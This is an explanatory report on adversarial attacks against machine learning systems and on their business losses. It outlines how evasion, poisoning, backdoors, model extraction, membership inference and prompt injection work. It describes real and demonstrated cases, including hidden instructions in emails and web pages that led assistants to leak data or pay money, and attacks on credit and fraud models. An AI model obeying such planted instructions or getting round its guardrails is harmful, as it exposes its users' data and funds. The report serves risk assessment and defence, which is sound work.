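# Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems: Risks by Sector and How to Express Their Business Consequences

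## What is an adversarial attack, and how does it turn into a loss?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system err, leak information or fail. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A bank might show a model several million past card payments, each marked honest or fraudulent, until it can tell the two apart fairly well. Attackers can interfere during this training stage or later, during deployment, when the finished model judges payments that nobody has marked yet.

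Models also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) classes ordinary errors, "hallucinations" (fluent but false answers) and software flaws as inherent risk, and reserves "adversarial" for deliberate acts by someone with a motive. The distinction matters when estimating losses. A bank can use last year's payments to measure how often its fraud model makes accidental errors, and next year's rate will probably be similar. An attacker, however, looks for profitable errors and repeats them.

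The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard classification of these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to break: the availability of the system, the integrity of its answers, or the privacy of the information in it. For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds misuse, meaning attempts to get round the owner's restrictions on the output. Hamin (2026) has drafted a new edition with the same title. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November with a separate index of attacks on agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as sending email, and is accepting comments until 18 December. (The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"; a recent executive order changed the term for US agencies, according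 to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The 2025 edition stands until NIST finishes the new one, and the terms below follow the 2025 edition with two small departures.

### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input to a finished model so that the model misjudges it. Researchers have, for example, stuck black and white stickers on a road sign and so made an image classifier misread it. Most of the research literature describes evasion with one short formula. Let x be the original input, y the correct answer and f the model. The attacker seeks a changed input x′ such that

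distance(x′, x) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The Greek letter epsilon, ε, is the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Suppose each pixel in a photograph has a brightness from 0 to 255, and distance is measured as the largest change to any one pixel. If ε is 8, the attacker may raise or lower each pixel's brightness by at most 8, which a person would hardly notice. Other distance measures count how many pixels have changed or add up the changes over the whole picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

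The attacker has to search for x′. One who can see inside the model computes, for each pixel, which direction of change would most increase the model's error, changes the pixels slightly in those directions, reduces any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. Vassilev and colleagues trace this use of optimisation to two groups who discovered it independently in 2013, although other researchers had already fooled simple spam filters in 2004.

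The formula suits photographs because a small numerical change leaves the picture looking the same, so the correct answer stays the same too. Loan records lack this property. A field like employment status cannot change by a small amount. Other fields depend on one another, so a record with a new debt figure and the old monthly repayment is inconsistent. There is also no natural way to compare a thousand dollars of income with a change of postcode, so "distance" has little meaning. A dishonest applicant is constrained by whether the lender will ask for a payslip, which ε does not measure. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in network security, where two research teams found that methods borrowed from images produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

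In a document, the size of an edit is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the word "not" can reverse a contract, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. One attack on chatbots replaced a forbidden word with a drawing of that word made out of keyboard characters. The text changed enormously but its meaning stayed the same, and the chatbot gave an answer it would otherwise have refused. Even with images, the formula covers only some attacks. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey put on a wig before a face check to claim unemployment benefits as someone else, which is a change far beyond any reasonable ε. A buyer should therefore treat a passed test at a small ε as evidence only about small changes.

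Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. A spammer could send junk messages full of ordinary business vocabulary to a filter that keeps learning from new mail, until the filter starts blocking honest letters. Damage that broad tends to show up in routine accuracy checks. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model misbehaves only when a chosen signal is present. For example, a face recognition system might work properly except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular style of sunglasses as the managing director. To plant this backdoor, the attacker adds the sunglasses to some training pictures and labels them all with the director's name. The attacker must later show the sunglasses to the finished model, so a backdoor requires access to both the training data and the finished model's input.

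According to Vassilev, bad data makes up only about 0.001% of the training data in some attacks, or one item in 100,000. An attacker doesn't always have to break into a system to add it. Developers of large models gather text and pictures from all over the web, so an attacker can buy an expired web address that still appears on a published list of training material and put new content there.

Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. An insurer could submit a hundred thousand invented customers to a competitor's quotation page and train its own model on the prices that come back. The attacker can't make an exact copy but rarely needs one, because a model that performs about as well is enough. The attacker can also use the copy to practise evasion attacks in private. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy attack, but it has its own heading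 here because it harms the firm that built the model, whereas the attacks in the next paragraph mostly harm the people whose records were used to train it.

In a privacy attack, an attacker infers facts about a model's training data from the model or its answers. In membership inference, the best-studied kind, the attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on, so the simplest method checks whether the error on a given record is lower than the average for training records. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, gives the example of a model trained on the histories of criminals, where membership alone reveals that a person has been convicted or accused. The same attack would work just as well on a model trained on a public list of street names, but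 it would do no harm because membership would reveal nothing private.

Prompt injection, the newest of the five, is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in the same input. An attacker hides instructions in text or images that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an email assistant might read a message with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, then forward its owner's correspondence to a stranger. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct" for cases where the user is the attacker. The best-known direct attack is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to bypass its restrictions. Below, "prompt injection" on its own means the indirect kind, where the user is usually the victim.

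### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a system is secure or insecure means nothing without a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they want, know and can change. The procedure in No Starch Press' *AI Threats* starts with a drawing of the system and its boundaries. The security team identifies what is worth protecting, follows the data between components, and then lists the possible attacks, ranked by how likely and damaging each would be for that organisation. A start-up that rents a language model will end up with a different list from a multinational that sells one.

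Research papers state the attacker's knowledge more carefully than any other part of the threat model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal numbers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, like any customer. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know the model's design but not its numbers. Testers like white-box attacks because they show the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could really do, and keeping the model secret protects against them less than one might hope. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack using full knowledge of that model, and then use the same attack on the real target, where it often still succeeds.

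Motive gets less attention in the technical literature, but it may matter more to a business. OWASP compares two evasion attacks that seem similar. A spammer gains by getting a message past a filter and controls every word of it. A patient who sends in a photograph of a rash doesn't want a wrong diagnosis, so the second threat is theoretical unless the patient has another motive, such as painting on a rash to claim compensation from a restaurant.

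This report covers attacks on AI systems, not crimes committed with AI. NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile* of December 2025 also treats securing AI systems and thwarting attacks that criminals carry out with AI as separate areas of work. Using a clone of a director's voice to fool a bank's voice recognition system is an attack on AI because a model makes the mistake, whereas playing the same recording to a clerk over the telephone deceives a person and is outside the scope of this report. Jailbreaking a model to write scam letters involves both, since getting past the model's restrictions is an attack on it but writing the letters is not.

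### From attack to loss

Vassilev and colleagues are open about where their classification ends. They deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide what to do about these attacks. For that, one has to follow events past the model, and five links are enough to do so:

1. The attacker reaches an input.
2. The model errs.
3. A person or system acts on the error.
4. Harm follows.
5. Someone bears the cost.

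Suppose a company uses a language model to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. A fraudster emails an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier, with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank details. The model complies, the payment software sends $40,000 to the new account, the money disappears, and the company still owes the real supplier. A check at any step could have changed the outcome. If the company had accepted invoices only through a portal with a login, the file would never have arrived. A better-defended model might have ignored the hidden instruction. A clerk could have phoned the supplier, on the number already on file, before paying into an unfamiliar account. The bank could have held the first payment to a new payee for a day, long enough to recall it. Once the money is gone, fraud insurance can only shift the loss to the insurer.

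Some attacks don't exactly fit the wording of the links. In poisoning, the input at link 1 is training data, and months may pass before link 2. In extraction and privacy attacks, the "error" is that the model reveals more than its owner intended, and the attacker is the one who acts on it.

Most research and most vendors' claims concern link 2, where protection has a limit. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails (the rules that restrict what an AI system will do) can withstand every adversarial prompt. Better guardrails still make a successful prompt harder to find, but a company that relies on them alone is exposed if someone finds one. That is a good reason to spend some of the effort on link 3, where OWASP recommends human oversight and giving the model only the privileges its job requires. Agents make this harder because they act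 on their own output, without a clerk who can pick up the telephone first.

### Risk

NIST, in *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability × consequence.

NIST is revising the framework that contains this definition, but the idea is much older than AI and will surely remain. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size gives an average, which describes frequent small losses better than a rare one that could close the company. A later section explains how to estimate the probability and the size.

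The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's technical goal in a test. It covers only link 2 and assumes that someone has tried the attack, so it is not the probability in this formula, though people often read it that way. Suppose hidden instructions in invoices fool a company's model 90% of the time. The company receives two such invoices a year, a clerk's telephone call catches 19 out of 20 of the bad payments, and a typical payment is $40,000. The average loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 × $40,000, or $3,600 a year. Now suppose an attack on a shop's automatic refund system works only 2% of the time, but bots make 200,000 attempts a year, nobody checks the refunds, and each costs $30. The average loss is 200,000 × 0.02 × $30, or $120,000 a year. A manager who ranked these attacks by success rate would fix the invoice problem first, even though the refund attack causes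 the larger loss.

Consequences also depend on whose harm is counted. NIST includes harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to organisations, so an attack can be a small risk to the company that runs a model and a large one to the people subject to its decisions. On likelihood, the same document warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that appear in operation. A tester usually has time, permission and a clean copy of the model, while a criminal may have none of these but may think of an attack the tester did not.

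## How often are machine learning systems attacked outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how often attackers target machine learning systems, although every estimate of loss depends on this frequency. The evidence comes from catalogues of known cases, scans of the web and surveys of companies, which each measure something different.

The best-known catalogue is ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attack techniques and case studies. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. In a fact sheet on ATLAS, MITRE (2023) rightly says that "real world attacks on AI-enabled systems are happening", but the catalogue contains tests as well as crimes. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, labels a fraud against a Chinese tax system as an "incident". It labels *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, in which MITRE's own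 testers attacked a commercial face identification service, as an "exercise". Anyone who counts the entries without reading the labels will overestimate the amount of crime. CTID, a research centre within MITRE, has since helped to add new case studies and a way to filter techniques by maturity.

### Eight cases and six tests

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked how many of the famous cases were real in the ordinary sense, meaning that somebody maliciously attacked a business or government outside a research setting. They started from the ATLAS case studies. They discarded any that had no other detailed source and any in which people fooled the system by purely human effort, then added some well-known papers that claim to describe practical attacks. This left eight cases, which they checked for six problems:

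1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could have largely prevented it with existing measures outside machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting with tidy data.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or even a live system, but without malice.
6. A third party found the weakness and told the victim, who fixed it, and criminal use may never have been confirmed.

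Seven of the eight cases had at least one problem. One research team printed a patterned sticker that stopped a face recognition system from identifying the person wearing it on a hat, but such a strange sticker attracts attention. Another team copied a translation service for one pair of languages. The service handled more than 100 languages, so copying all of it would have meant repeating the attack over 5,000 times. An attack on voice recognition seemed to need a room of known size. Three more cases, involving an anti-virus product, a spam filter and a face recognition company's exposed files, were weaknesses that outsiders disclosed to the owners.

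The other two are the Chinese tax fraud and Google's complaint in 2011 that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Microsoft denied the complaint, and the copying would have needed no machine learning anyway. That leaves one clear crime against a model. (The tax fraud has only the third problem, which concerns whether the victim could have stopped the attack. A burglary through an unlocked window is still a burglary.)

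Eight cases chosen because people had written about them can't give a rate. Raff and colleagues therefore also judged each type of attack by how much the attacker would need to know. Their ratings apply to an average company:

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extraction and privacy attacks | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
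| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the defender is negligent. An "impractical" attack would require the attacker to spend too much to get the necessary information. A "solvable" attack could happen, but the defender has a good remedy other than a robust model, which is a model built to keep giving correct answers under attack. For privacy attacks, the remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that answers reveal little about any one person's record. The US Census Bureau and Google have both used it. A "realistic" attack has a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect. A later section explains the same paper's formula for when a robust model is worth its cost.

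Raff and colleagues say that the ratings in this grid rest on their own judgement, though some have better support than others. For evasion, they cite a 2021 experiment in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge, compared with 100% with full knowledge. Anti-virus software is an exception in the white-box column because anyone can buy the product and take it apart, and Raff and colleagues accept that a company selling it needs a robust model.

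The poisoning row looks weakest. Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker who must change a lot of data would do better by other means, but some of the attacks that Vassilev describes require changing very little. Raff and colleagues also recommend a digital signature on each item of training data, which reveals later tampering. A signature can't help if the item was already poisoned when the developer collected it from the web. A later section covers the evidence on poisoning in medicine.

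### The tax-office fraud

Prosecutors in Shanghai said a criminal group had deceived the face check on a government platform for issuing tax invoices. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on a black market. It used an app to turn the photographs into videos of nodding, blinking faces, which it fed to the system in place of live pictures from a phone's camera. Passing the check allowed the group's shell company to issue fake invoices to clients. The prosecutors said the two defendants had been operating since 2018.

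This was an evasion attack, but it did not involve small changes to pixels. It was also a crime that caused real losses, though their size is unclear. MITRE gives "losses of over $77 million", and Raff and colleagues write that the attackers obtained $77 million by invoicing the government. The prosecutors' figure of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, was the value of the fake invoices, which went to the shell company's clients. A company that buys a fake invoice uses it to claim costs it never had and so pays less tax. The seller's fee and the state's lost tax are each normally a fraction of the amount on the invoice.

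In another Chinese case, described in VATupdate's *Unveiling a five layer fake invoice network* (2025), 29 shell companies issued fake invoices involving 260 million yuan, and the authorities confiscated 9.55 million yuan of illegal gains, less than 4% of that amount. At the same ratio, the Shanghai group would have made about $2.8 million. One comparison proves very little, and this one leaves out the lost tax. Still, a risk manager who enters $77 million as the loss from an evasion attack is probably overstating it greatly.

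### The easiest route

Raff and colleagues' strongest argument is that attackers take the easiest route to what they want, and fooling a model is rarely the easiest. Someone who wanted a hospital to record a false cancer diagnosis could break into its systems and subtly alter a scan so that the diagnostic model misreads it, but once inside they could simply edit the patient's record. Malware writers can already get past anti-virus products with cheap, widely available tools that disguise a program. A competitor who wants an expensive language model can often wait for others to reproduce it. Open-source developers reproduced much of the ability of OpenAI's GPT within about a year of its exclusive licence to Microsoft. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays, because it earns more for less effort.

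I find nothing in the record of older attacks that contradicts this, but it doesn't follow that models are safe.

When a model replaces a human guard, the easiest way past security is to fool the model. In Wenzhou, local government employees clocked in for absent colleagues by showing an attendance system printed masks of the colleagues' faces, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). A human receptionist would have noticed the masks. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually, as companies improve their ordinary security. They advise governments, banks and suppliers of models to worry about such attacks now.

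### Prompt injection

The grid has no row for prompt injection, which is easy for attackers because it requires no mathematics and no copy of the model. They only need to get the model to read their text. An email can carry that text, and Vissers and Van hamme (2026) showed in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the description on a bank transfer can too. If an assistant can already read its user's files, hijacking it may be easier than breaking into the user's account.

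Most of the publicised cases are researchers' demonstrations. In 2025 the firm Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An outsider's email could make Copilot leak confidential information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it. It reported no known use against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The term "real-world" in the subtitle of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), is fair in that the attack worked on a commercial product, but it doesn't mean that the attack had victims.

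Researchers kept finding similar flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one from January, SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* another from the same year, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* a third from August. Microsoft fixed all three. Also in August, a researcher at the security firm Adversa showed that a web page could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's chats and personal details. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, that flaw still worked when the news came out, two months after the first warning.

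On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more Copilot flaws under the name ReLeak. They had used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, and criminals could presumably do the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft has fixed these flaws too and that Cato knew of no affected customers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered the same research under a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims, which a busy executive could easily mistake for a report of a real crime.

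There has been at least one confirmed theft. In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a digital wallet linked to Grok, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attacker reportedly asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass it to a trading program called Bankrbot, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankrbot treated the translation as an order and sent the money without a person checking it. Bankr, the company behind the program, says that about 80% of the funds were returned and the rest is in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The net loss may therefore be only $30,000 to $40,000.

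Another case affected more people, but its cause is less certain. In February 2026 an intruder published an unauthorised update to Cline, an AI assistant for programmers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, and it installed another AI agent on their computers without their permission. That agent wasn't malicious, and one security researcher considered the overall impact low. Another researcher had found that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the credentials needed to publish such an update. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports the attack and this finding but does not identify the intruder, so prompt injection is only a suspected cause.

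Attempted attacks are easier to count than their victims. Google looked for prompt injections in a public archive that holds 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly edition. It searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was suspicious, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI agents stay away. The few attempts to steal data were crude. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying counts. The archive also leaves out most social media and can't contain private email, which is how an attacker would have used EchoLeak.

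Forcepoint, a security company, found web pages with complete payment instructions for AI agents, and the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). In July the security company Zscaler reported a website that told AI agents to pay a small fee in cryptocurrency. Four of the 26 language models Zscaler tested (15%) paid, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's wallet had received some payments but none for the amount requested, so the attack had no visible victims. By August, criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

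Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because attackers can now do more with a hijacked assistant and AI agents make attacks cheaper to run. That seems right, so a company that bases next year's estimate on the few thefts so far will probably set it too low.

### Surveys and the 30% claim

A survey could in principle measure what share of companies have been attacked, but the older academic studies measured preparedness instead. In 2020 researchers interviewed 28 organisations and found that 25 were unprepared, a result that is often cited. Raff and colleagues cite another finding from the same interviews, that only six organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Both figures are now out of date because they come from before companies gave language models access to their email.

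Later studies also concentrate on awareness. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks on the interviewers' list. It also says that most research concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. Raff and colleagues consider those two attacks less realistic. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports interviews with industry professionals about their concerns and their employers' security policies. These findings don't show how many companies have suffered an attack.

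Surveys of incidents often come from firms that sell security or advice. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the security firm HiddenLayer found that 77% of companies had identified AI-related breaches, and the research and consulting firm Gartner found that 41% had experienced an AI security incident. Of the incidents in Gartner's figure, 60% were data compromises by insiders and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11% of organisations (0.41 × 0.27) experienced a malicious attack on AI infrastructure, and some of those attacks may have targeted ordinary servers rather than models.

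People also repeat a claim that 30% of companies have suffered adversarial attacks. VentureBeat reported that "nearly 30%" of organisations using AI have experienced data poisoning, citing a 2023 Gartner report. Its article doesn't give the report's title, the sample or the question asked, so readers can't check the figure from the article. The article also includes a forecast that 30% of AI cyberattacks will use poisoning, model theft or altered inputs. Someone may have mistaken this share of attacks for a share of companies, although this is only a guess.

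The claim is hard to reconcile with the case research. Raff and colleagues looked specifically for black-box and grey-box poisoning cases and found none, and they mention a 2022 review of the poisoning literature that identified no real-life examples. Undetected poisoning could explain part of the gap, but the surveyed companies could not have reported attacks they had not detected. The 30% figure is not a sound basis for a loss estimate unless someone produces the original question and sample.

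### Attacks that nobody reports or notices

Known cases are still likely to be an undercount. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) counts 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to the end of 2024, covering AI failures of every kind, not only attacks. The database relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit reports, and a bank that loses money through its own model has little reason to tell them. Anyone can look up the theft from the Grok-linked wallet because it happened on a public blockchain, but if an accounting assistant paid a false invoice, the only record might be in the company's own books.

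Victims may also not know they have been attacked. A fraudulent payment that gets past a model looks like an honest one, and if the customer complains later, the bank will probably record fraud rather than an attack on its model. Someone copying a model sends queries much like any other customer's. A backdoor does nothing until the attacker uses it. In ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers found in ChatGPT's research tool in 2025, the stolen data would have left from the provider's servers, so the victim's own security logs might have contained no trace of the theft.

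Bait can expose some of this. Between July and November 2026, a team at the cybersecurity firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys. Outsiders later tried to use bait that had passed through at least three providers, sometimes within hours, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts as well. These thefts don't count as adversarial attacks, because the thieves broke into the providers' systems and didn't have to fool a model, but they show that a lot of data can be stolen before anyone checks.

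A company can learn more about attacks on its own systems than anyone knows about attacks worldwide. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions thoroughly to estimate an upper limit on the share that are attacks. If the checkers examine n decisions and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n. For 3,000 decisions, the limit is one in 1,000, so a model that makes a million decisions a year could still face up to 1,000 attacks. The checkers will also miss any attack they can't recognise.

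## What do banks and investors stand to lose?

Attacks on financial models pay more directly than attacks on photo classifiers, because someone who fools a loan model gets the loan. Attackers also supply much of the model's data, since borrowers fill in their own applications and card thieves choose what to buy, where and for how much. They can also keep trying, and a thief with a thousand stolen card numbers can learn something from every payment the bank refuses.

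Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, cite worldwide losses of $33.41 billion from card payment fraud in 2024. That total includes fraud that involved no attempt to mislead a model, so it is not an estimate of the cost of adversarial attacks. The size of the losses does help explain why banks use models, since nobody could check every payment by hand.

Sometimes the loss falls on someone other than the bank. If a company fools the models its investors use, the investors lose money, and if someone hijacks a bank's chatbot, the first victim is probably a customer.

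### Which fields an attacker can change

A loan file combines what the applicant claims with what other people have recorded. Anyone testing a model has to decide which fields an attacker could alter, and researchers disagree. Zeng's team and Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, 2026) both used loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, but treated different sets of fields as alterable.

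| Study and data | Attacker can change | Attacker can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, loans | Income, purpose, loan amount, length of loan | Credit-bureau records, the platform's internal data |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues, loans | Income, purpose, postcode, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of card limit in use | Everything else, including loan amount and length |
| Zeng and colleagues, online payments | Details of the payment | Internal risk measures |

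Both lists are defensible. Lenders usually get card balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant can't type in a lower one, but could pay the card down for a month with money from a relative. An applicant also can't quickly create a ten-year-old account, but a fraudster could take over someone else's. A more useful list would give the price of changing each field, which neither study attempts.

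### Impossible records

Zeng and colleagues tested models on four public datasets: card payments, online payments, simulated card payments and 1.3 million Lending Club loans. They ran the same attack in three ways. First, they let it change any field within a set limit. Second, they discarded every record from the first attack that broke the data's rules. Third, they kept the attack within those rules at each step of its search, and in the strictest version they also locked the fields a real attacker couldn't reach.

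Each field could change by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation of annual income is about $61,600, so an applicant could overstate income by up to about $6,200.

The most important rule for the loans concerns the monthly payment, which depends on the amount borrowed, L, the monthly interest rate, r, and the number of months, t:

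payment = L × r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A $10,000 loan at 1% interest a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of $332. If an attack reduces the recorded loan amount to $9,000 but leaves the payment at $332, the record is inconsistent, because the payment should be $299. The lender's software can reject such a record before it reaches the model.

The table gives the Lending Club results, averaged over three runs. An attack counts as successful if it produces a valid record that changes the model's prediction. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model finds bad loans without raising false alarms. It was 0.308 before any attack.

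| Treatment of the rules | Successful attacks | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| Used as a filter afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Enforced during the attack | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Enforced, with unreachable fields locked | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

A bank that filters out invalid records only after the test would see its model's score slip from 0.308 to 0.306 and conclude that the model was safe. The bank should keep the filter in its live system, but the few records that survive it don't measure what an attacker could do. The attack had produced thousands of records that no applicant would send, since a lender's website normally calculates the monthly payment itself. When the attack was required to produce valid records, it did so easily.

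The test set held roughly 26,800 loans, so the 2,832 changed predictions are about one in ten. Some of these may be good borrowers whom the model would now reject, so the figure is not the share of bad borrowers who would get a loan. The model was also weak to begin with. Ranking the loans at random would score about 0.20, the share that defaulted.

Locking fields made the attack more successful because every changed prediction was then on a valid record. Without the locks, about a quarter were on records that broke some other rule. The total number of changed predictions stayed almost the same because the model depended heavily on fields that borrowers control. But on the online payments, the locks cut successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3, because most of the useful information was in fields that the payer couldn't change. A bank can apply this by designing models that give more weight to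 information applicants don't supply.

These figures come from a small neural network, but many banks use models built from decision trees. In a separate black-box test that ignored the rules, an attack changed 2,797 of the neural network's predictions on Lending Club loans but only 290 of a tree model's. On the online payments, the models' ranking also depended on the test method. The neural network ranked first of three when the test ignored the rules and last when the testers filtered the results. A bank comparing two suppliers' robustness scores should therefore ask whether both enforced the rules during the attack, and which fields they locked.

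### Training on attacked loans

One simple defence, which pulls extreme values back into the normal range, didn't help in FraudBench, probably because a change of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes a value outside that range. Adversarial training, or training a model on attacked examples, worked much better and raised the Lending Club score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316.

Niewzwaag and colleagues examined this defence in more detail for peer-to-peer lending, in which a platform matches borrowers with investors. They used nearly 400,000 loans, three kinds of model and four kinds of attack. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulted loan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repaid one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

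The attackers in this study tried to look like people who will repay, as a dishonest borrower would. Against the simplest model, a white-box attack lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.862 and the number of predicted defaults from 17,232 to 15,947, out of about 62,600 loans. The attack didn't change the share of good borrowers the model identified correctly, so the roughly 1,300 borrowers no longer flagged were people who really did default. They account for 2% of all the loans, assuming every future defaulter attacks with full knowledge of the model.

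AUROC can make an attack look milder than it is. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will alter a prediction, lowered the most complex model's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.856, but the share of defaulters the model caught fell from 76% to 51%. Lenders lose money on the defaulters they miss, so they should ask for the share caught as well as the AUROC.

Some results of adversarial training look too good. One model reached an AUROC of 0.98 under attack, well above the 0.905 it had scored on honest data before the extra training. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks always changed the fields by the same amount, so the model learned to recognise the change itself. A real applicant who lies about income has no reason to lie by that exact amount. Models trained this way were no better than ordinary ones against a cruder attack that pushed values to their extremes.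 Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and barely reduced accuracy on honest applications. Loans from a second platform, Prosper, showed the same pattern. A lender that doesn't know how applicants will cheat should probably start with the mixture.

### Is the 5% real money?

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) comes closer to estimating the financial loss from an attack. A white-box attack reduced a credit model's AUROC from 0.735 to 0.658, and the expected loss on the whole loan portfolio rose from 15,071 to 15,841, or about 5%. This is a change in expected loss under one attack, so it doesn't show that attacks add 5% to a lender's bad debts.

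That reading is probably wrong. The paper calculates expected loss for each loan as

probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed,

and adds up the results. The attack changes the model's inputs, so it can change the predicted probability of default. It doesn't change who eventually defaults. The 5% therefore looks like a change in the model's own forecast, although Baviskar doesn't say so. The paper also reports that, among the loans the model considered riskiest, predicted defaults exceeded actual defaults under attack, which fits this interpretation.

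An attack can raise a bank's forecast loss without raising its actual loss. Suppose a bank has 100 loans of $10,000 each, ten borrowers will default, and the bank will recover nothing from them. The model gives every borrower a 10% risk of default, so the expected loss is $100,000. The attack in the paper pushes each prediction away from the truth. If it raises the predicted risk to 11% for the 90 good borrowers and lowers it to 6% for the ten bad ones, the expected loss rises 5% to $105,000 because good borrowers outnumber bad ones. The same ten people still default, and the bank still loses $100,000.

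Real attackers would want to look less risky, so the bank's expected loss would fall, as the number of predicted defaults did in the peer-to-peer study. Its actual losses would grow because it would approve more bad loans. A bank that watches for attacks by waiting for its expected loss to rise could therefore miss them. It might also set aside less money against bad debts when it needed more.

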